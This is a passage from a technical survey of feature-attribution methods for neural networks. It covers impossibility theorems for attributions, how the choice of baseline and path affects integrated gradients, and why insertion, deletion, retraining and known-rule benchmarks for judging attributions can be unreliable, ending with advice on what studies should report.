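People often use attributions to answer local questions, such as whether raising an applicant's income would raise the model's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of methods can't answer such questions reliably. The theorem concerns one feature, within a distance δ of its current value, and has three conditions:

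- The method is complete. Also, if a model has no interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own part of the model alone. The paper calls this second property linearity, but it is a narrower requirement than the linearity axiom.
- The feature can take values beyond δ on both sides, and the baseline has some chance of falling in this outer range. A single baseline must therefore differ from the input by more than δ in that feature.
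- The possible models include every function that follows a chosen behaviour within δ and consists of two linear pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear too.

Now take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any test that tries to tell them apart from the attribution alone. The test's sensitivity is its lowest chance of recognising the second behaviour, over all models that have it, and its specificity is the same for the first behaviour. The theorem states that

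specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the model already achieves a sum of 1.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0, the input 1 and δ = 0.5, and compare

- 0.5 + |x − 0.5|, which rises near the input
- 1.5 − |x − 0.5|, which falls near the input

Both models output 1 at both the baseline and the input, so both attributions are zero. A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that made this inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on patients' survival.

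A realistic path can't help here, since every value between 0 and 1 might already be realistic. It also can't help when there are many features. The models in the proof have no interactions between features, so every path from the same baseline gives them the same attributions.

The theorem doesn't cover every method discussed so far. Some baselines lie too close to the input or depend on the model, most weighted methods aren't complete, and projected gradients can assign attribution to features that don't affect the model's output. The fact that the theorem doesn't apply to these methods doesn't show that they are any better for answering local questions.

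The theorem also concerns the worst case over all possible models, but a user may know more than the attribution, such as how the model was trained. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. For between a quarter and half of these models, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope. The published statement omits a condition that the proof requires, which is that the baselines average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the published conditions, the signs disagree for only about 2% of the models.

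They also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each attribution method to infer whether increasing a single feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range while holding the others fixed. IG and approximate Shapley values were close to chance in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

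Because the test holds the other features fixed, it measures whether a method is true to the model and would penalize one designed to be true to the data. The image results concern individual pixels and don't show whether attributions can identify important regions. The experiments included no curved paths.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a network responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark's pixels many times and record the output. For ten pixels and a model with a known limit on how steeply its output can change, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

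### Responses to the theorem

Later papers often describe the theorem loosely. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but IG satisfies both of the required properties. The theorem shows that having these properties doesn't make a method informative about local behaviour. Taimeskhanov and Garreau come closer when they attribute the failure to very general assumptions about the model.

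*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts the theorem with its own impossibility result, which needs only simple functions and one group of correlated features. The earlier theorem needs a rich family of possible models, but its counterexamples are simple, so the paper is not quite right to describe it as concerning complex functions with many linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* recommends scoring groups of features instead of single features. On the circle, this would remove the ambiguity caused by c, but the two one-feature models above would still get the same attribution.

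*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a separate result that rankings of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. With the copied feature, for example, one model may use x₁ and an equally accurate one may use x₂, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can reverse after retraining.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, add a further negative result. They consider all models that could have produced a given prediction, and call an explanation informative if it narrows them down to a less complex set. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be small. They analyse the gradient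 at the input and expect many of their results to carry over to explanations derived from it. IG also uses gradients at other points along its path, so the results don't directly apply to IG.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how smooth or simple a model is, or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. For a path method, the disclosure would need to cover how the model responds to changes that move an input off the data manifold, because in the circle example, a realistic path did not determine that response.

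## How are baselines and paths compared, and can the tests be trusted?

The theorems leave the choice of baseline and path open, so researchers compare the options by experiment. Because nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, most experiments check attributions indirectly, for example by removing the features with the highest attributions and recording how the model's output changes.

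### Insertion and deletion, step by step

The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature, or the top few per cent of pixels, with another value, such as black.
3. Run the model and record its output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next features in the ranking until nothing of the original image is left.
5. Average the recorded outputs. This is the area under the curve that plots output against the share of features removed.

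A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so lower scores are better. The insertion test starts from the fully replaced image and restores the original features, highest-ranked first, so higher scores are better.

For example, suppose a model scores images of four pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1:

F = 0.4 + 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.3x₃ − 0.1x₄

The image to explain has two white pixels followed by two black ones, (1, 1, 0, 0), and its score is 1. IG gives attributions of (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) from a black baseline and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.1) from a white one. If tied pixels keep their original order, the deletion curves are:

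| Removed pixels become | Baseline used for IG | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.450 |
| Black | White | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.750 |
| White | Black | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.825 |
| White | White | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.625 |

Both attributions describe the model correctly, but each scores higher only when the test replaces pixels with its own baseline colour. The ranking also reverses in the insertion test, where the black-baseline attribution scores 0.95 and the white-baseline one 0.65 if the test starts from a black image, but 0.775 and 0.975 if it starts from a white one.

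Both tests ignore the size of the attributions, and they have two further problems with photographs. Much of a pixel's original value can be inferred from its neighbours, so removing that pixel alone removes little information. A half-replaced photograph is also unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image looks strange, not because it has lost evidence for the class.

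### The test has a baseline of its own

The reversal in the table happens with any linear model. Replacing feature i with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which equals IG's attribution to that feature from the baseline b. The best deletion score comes from making the largest reductions first, so IG from b gets the best possible score on any deletion or insertion test that uses b as the replacement. Interactions between features weaken this rule in deep networks, but a method can still benefit from using the same baseline as the test.

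In 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that its network classified correctly. It used 500 samples per method and replaced the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred copy. Baselines of training images or uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. The article leaves to future work whether a noise baseline would similarly gain from a test that replaces pixels with noise. It also notes that equal sample numbers may be unfair, because some baselines need more samples than others.

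To deal with neighbouring pixels, the article also removed a box around each map's centre of mass. All the methods then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. A random map's box often covers the object too, because the object is usually near the middle of a photograph, as is the centre of mass of random noise.

### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied the test's own baseline in much more detail. They computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored them with eleven kinds of replacement:

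- zeros or a random colour
- uniform or Gaussian noise
- the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- the image with the strengths or the phases of its spatial frequencies scrambled

The deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. The insertion rankings were far more stable. In a test of a vision transformer with 6,000 explanations and nine replacements, the deletion rankings were just as unreliable, and the insertion rankings were somewhat less stable than in the earlier test.

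Picard and colleagues give a reason to distrust insertion rankings even when they are stable. They measured how unusual each partly replaced image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. Insertion starts from a completely replaced image, so any ranking that quickly makes the image look normal to the network scores well. Rankings can therefore agree across different replacements without reflecting how the network treats ordinary photographs.

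The paper also proves that the best attribution method for a linear model depends on the test. When the test replaces features with zeros, the best ranking follows wᵢxᵢ, which favours IG with a zero baseline and the gradient times the input. When the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1, the best ranking depends only on the weights. This noise averages 1/2, so adding it to feature i raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average, and the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the smallest weight. The plain gradient ranks features in the opposite order, so the paper is wrong to conclude that it and SmoothGrad are optimal in this test. The error doesn't affect the main result, that the best ranking depends on the replacement.

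Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent measure. Picard and colleagues tested this difference with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods, and the ranking still depended on the replacement. They suspect that Blücher's study found more stability because its replacements removed little information. Kim and colleagues used the same difference, called DiffID, to compare latent paths, so their results may depend on the replacement too.

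### A replacement made for each model

A good replacement should remove information without making the image too unusual. Picard and colleagues found that existing replacements trade off these goals, since those that lowered the network's class scores most also moved the image furthest from the training data. Many replacements also weren't empty to the network, as ResNet-50 often confidently classified images containing only the replacement as some object.

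Filling the removed region with a generative model produces a more realistic image, but it can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the test removes the snow, the generator is likely to fill the region with new snow, and if the test removes the dog, the generator may add more snow. In one example, two very different rankings led to nearly the same reconstructed image, so their deletion scores would be similar.

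Picard and colleagues therefore propose a replacement that depends on the model but not on the photograph. They search for an image that produces zeros at the input of the network's last layer, by minimising

‖h(ℱ⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))‖²

Here h(x) is the list of values that the last layer receives for image x, and ℱ⁻¹ turns spatial frequencies into an image. The search adjusts only the phases φ, which determine where patterns appear. It keeps the strengths r at their average for the dataset, so that the result has some of the texture of a photograph. If the search succeeds, only the last layer's constant terms determine the output. The resulting image isn't quite Tan's maximum-entropy baseline, because those terms may favour some classes over others.

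The resulting images differed greatly among nine networks, which supports the claim that no single image is empty for every model. They also offered a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because zeros before the last layer limit both what the class scores can contain and the distance to the nearest training image in that layer. The search may also stop at an imperfect solution. A better balance is a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that the new replacement ranks attribution methods more accurately.

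### Retraining, human annotations and random weights

Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how much accuracy drops. Because the new network has seen the replacement pixels during training, it can learn to ignore them. ROAR takes a lot of computation, since each attribution method and each share of removed pixels requires training a new network.

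ROAR shows whether the removed pixels contained information that a network needs for the task, but not whether the original network used them. If x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the original model uses only x₁, removing x₁ hardly lowers the retrained model's accuracy, because that model can use x₂ instead. An attribution that correctly credits x₁ therefore scores poorly. The retrained model could also infer the class from the shape of the removed area, for instance if that area traces the outline of a fireboat.

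Another approach compares the map with a hand-drawn box around the object. The pointing game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the box, and intersection over union measures how well the top-ranked area matches the box. Sarpong and Commey caution that using these scores confuses plausibility, or agreement with people, with faithfulness to the model. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, an edge detector that ignores the network beat IG on one collection of photographs. High overlap is therefore useful mainly when the goal is to locate objects.

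Kim and colleagues applied the randomised-model check to MA-GIG. This check compares a method's attribution map with the one it produces after the network's weights are replaced with random ones. If the map hardly changes, the method may be responding mainly to the image. Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a wrong map can also change with the weights.

Sarpong and Commey describe the check as necessary but not sufficient, but an example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests that even "necessary" is too strong. The example uses images of handwritten digits overlaid with scattered noise whose brightness encodes the correct digit. On these images, expected gradients produced matching maps for a network with over 99% accuracy and a network with random weights. The example is artificial, but it shows that a reasonable explanation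 can fail the check on unusual data.

### Models whose rule is known

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task or a model with a known answer. A simple example is decoy MNIST, which adds a patch to the top left corner of each handwritten digit image. The patch's brightness reveals the label. For the digit y, the brightness is 255 · y/9, so a 3 has a patch of brightness 85. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* trained a network to over 99% accuracy on these images, then removed the patch from the test images to confirm that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted the patch. A smoothed edge detector highlighted the digit, which most people would expect to see.

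The same images can also reveal a bad baseline. The patch for the digit 0 is black, so IG from a black image gives it zero attribution even though the patch identifies the digit. Expected gradients can give it some attribution because they use training images as baselines, and most of those have a brighter patch. But the paths are still straight lines, so this comparison doesn't show whether a more realistic path helps.

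In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) know their models' rules more precisely because they set all the weights by hand. They built 14 graph neural networks, in which atoms exchange numerical messages along chemical bonds. Each network outputs 1 if a molecule contains a particular arrangement of atoms, called a motif, and 0 otherwise. The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules. A correct explanation ranks every atom in the motif above every other atom.

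These networks also avoid the usual doubt about whether a baseline really represents missing input. An atom whose features are all zero can't send or receive messages, so a baseline of zeros has the same effect as removing the atoms, and the output is always 0. If IG makes mistakes with this baseline, the baseline is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

With one version of the networks' final step, IG ranked the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs, more than any of the other six methods tested. But for one motif it failed on about 15% of molecules. The cause lies in the intermediate points. In one example, a nitrogen atom is bonded to four carbons, one of which isn't part of the motif. A unit inside the network counts the carbons. Each message is a product of three quantities (the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond), and IG scales all three by its position α on the path, so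 the unit's value is

ReLU(4α³ − 3)

This is 0 until α reaches about 0.91, and then rises to 1. In that last stretch of the path, the irrelevant carbon helps raise the count, so it receives credit. The network gives the right answer whether that carbon is present or absent, but its output can drop to 0 when the carbon is only partly present, which never happens in a real molecule.

This is unusually clear evidence that intermediate points alone can make an attribution wrong. Even an intermediate point close to the input can be misleading. The irrelevant carbon's gradient peaks at about α = 0.98, so giving less weight to the early part of the path wouldn't fix the error.

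Matuszek and colleagues then built another network for one of the motifs that included redundant calculations about neighbouring atoms. It made the same predictions for real molecules as the original, but IG now spread credit to atoms outside the motif. They don't claim that such failures are common in trained networks, and they warn against using the benchmark mainly to rank explanation methods.

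Even a known rule may not settle which atoms should get credit. If a molecule contains the same motif twice, either copy is enough for an output of 1, but the benchmark counts the atoms of both as relevant. In a version of the networks that takes the maximum over atoms, the gradient may reach only one copy. IG ranked the atoms perfectly for only one of the 14 motifs in this version, partly because the benchmark requires credit for both copies.

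### Checking gradients against equations

Higgs and colleagues used known equations instead of a known network. Their network forecasts the state of the two-lobed Lorenz-63 system a quarter of a time unit ahead. From the system's equations, they can calculate exactly how a small change in x, y or z affects the true forecast. They put these exact derivatives into each explanation method's formula to get a reference for that method. The reference for IG uses the same mean-state baseline and straight-line path as IG itself.

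The attribution methods matched their own references well, apart from one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The correlation between the sizes of the attributions was 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for references built for a different kind of attribution method. This suggests that the network's gradients resemble the true ones along IG's path. The match can't show that the mean state is a good baseline or that the straight line is a good path, because the reference uses both too.

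The explanations were often least accurate where the forecasts were best. On the two lobes, small errors grow slowly, so a network can forecast well there even if its gradients are wrong. Between the lobes, a small change can send the system to a different lobe, and the network's gradients were closer to the true ones there. This also raises a problem for tests that reward stable attributions. Higgs and colleagues point out that an unstable explanation may be correct where small changes have large effects.

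Neither WOMBAT nor the Lorenz-63 study tested a path designed to stay near real data. With the Lorenz equations, one could compute the reference along a path of states that the system visits and check whether the network's attributions are more accurate there than on the straight line. The closest existing test may be the two crescents in the Geodesic IG paper, where a path through neighbouring points scored better than IG, although that paper was testing its own method.

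### When papers disagree

New methods usually win in the papers that introduce them. Authors know their own method best, may tune it on the test they report, and often run older methods with default settings. Comparisons by other researchers are therefore especially valuable, including comparisons between two older methods in a paper that promotes a third. Several rankings have reversed in this way:

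| Comparison | One result | Opposite result | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold IG and IG | Manifold IG was better in Zaher and colleagues' tests | IG was better in eight of nine settings in Kim and colleagues' tests | The measures, the classifiers' training images, and up to 300 rounds of path optimisation against 2 |
| IG² and IG | IG² was better on pets and ImageNet with ResNet-18 in Kim and colleagues' tests | IG was better on insertion for all six networks in Martino and Tschiatschek's tests | The scores and most of the networks |
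| Discretized IG and IG | Discretized IG was better in eight of nine settings in Sanyal and Ren's tests | IG was better in all nine settings when Enguehard used masks | The baseline |
| Mask and padding baselines for text | Masks were better in all nine of Enguehard's settings | Masks were the worst of four baselines in Aghababaei and colleagues' tests | The task, the model's training and the scoring |

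Only the reversal for Discretized IG has a clear cause, because Enguehard tested both baselines and the winner changed with the baseline. In the other rows, several things changed at once.

Independent tests have reproduced some results. Guided IG beat IG on ImageNet in tests by Walker and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Martino and Tschiatschek. These groups used similar insertion and deletion tests, so their agreement is good evidence that the scores are reproducible, but weaker evidence that Guided IG explains the networks more accurately. Singhi and Kumari, who had no method of their own to promote, mostly confirmed IDGI's improvements. None of these independent tests settles whether a path built with a generative model is better.

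Different tests can also disagree about the same methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods, where the median correlation between rankings of the same features was below 0.5. But methods can disagree simply because they answer different questions. Before calling such a disagreement substantive, Sarpong and Commey recommend three checks:

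1. Both methods should explain the same output and assign credit to the same units, such as pixels or regions.
2. They should use the same baseline and treat absent features in the same way.
3. Each result should be close to what the method gives with many more samples.

### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey turn this advice into a ten-item reporting checklist, based on five choices that can change an attribution. Two of these, the baseline and the path, apply to every path method. The other three are how the method defines the output when features are absent, how it alters inputs, and what quantity it passes backwards through the network. They consider baseline dependence a failure only when a study doesn't state the baseline or presents its attribution as the only correct one.

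Their own advice on images is less careful. They call a zero baseline "almost always wrong" and a blurred or average image more appropriate, citing *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. But that article explains the weaknesses of all these baselines and does not name a best one.

A study that uses a path method should report at least the exact baseline, the path, the number of steps and the remaining completeness error. It should also state whether the attributions explain a raw class score or a probability. If it uses a generative model, it should report how the classifier scores the reconstructed input.

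Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting any disagreements between them. For insertion and deletion, a study should name the replacement value and repeat the test with other values, including at least one that doesn't match any method's baseline. A study of a new path should also compare it with IG from several shared baselines, since Spectral IG's lead over IG nearly vanished when both methods started from a blurred image.
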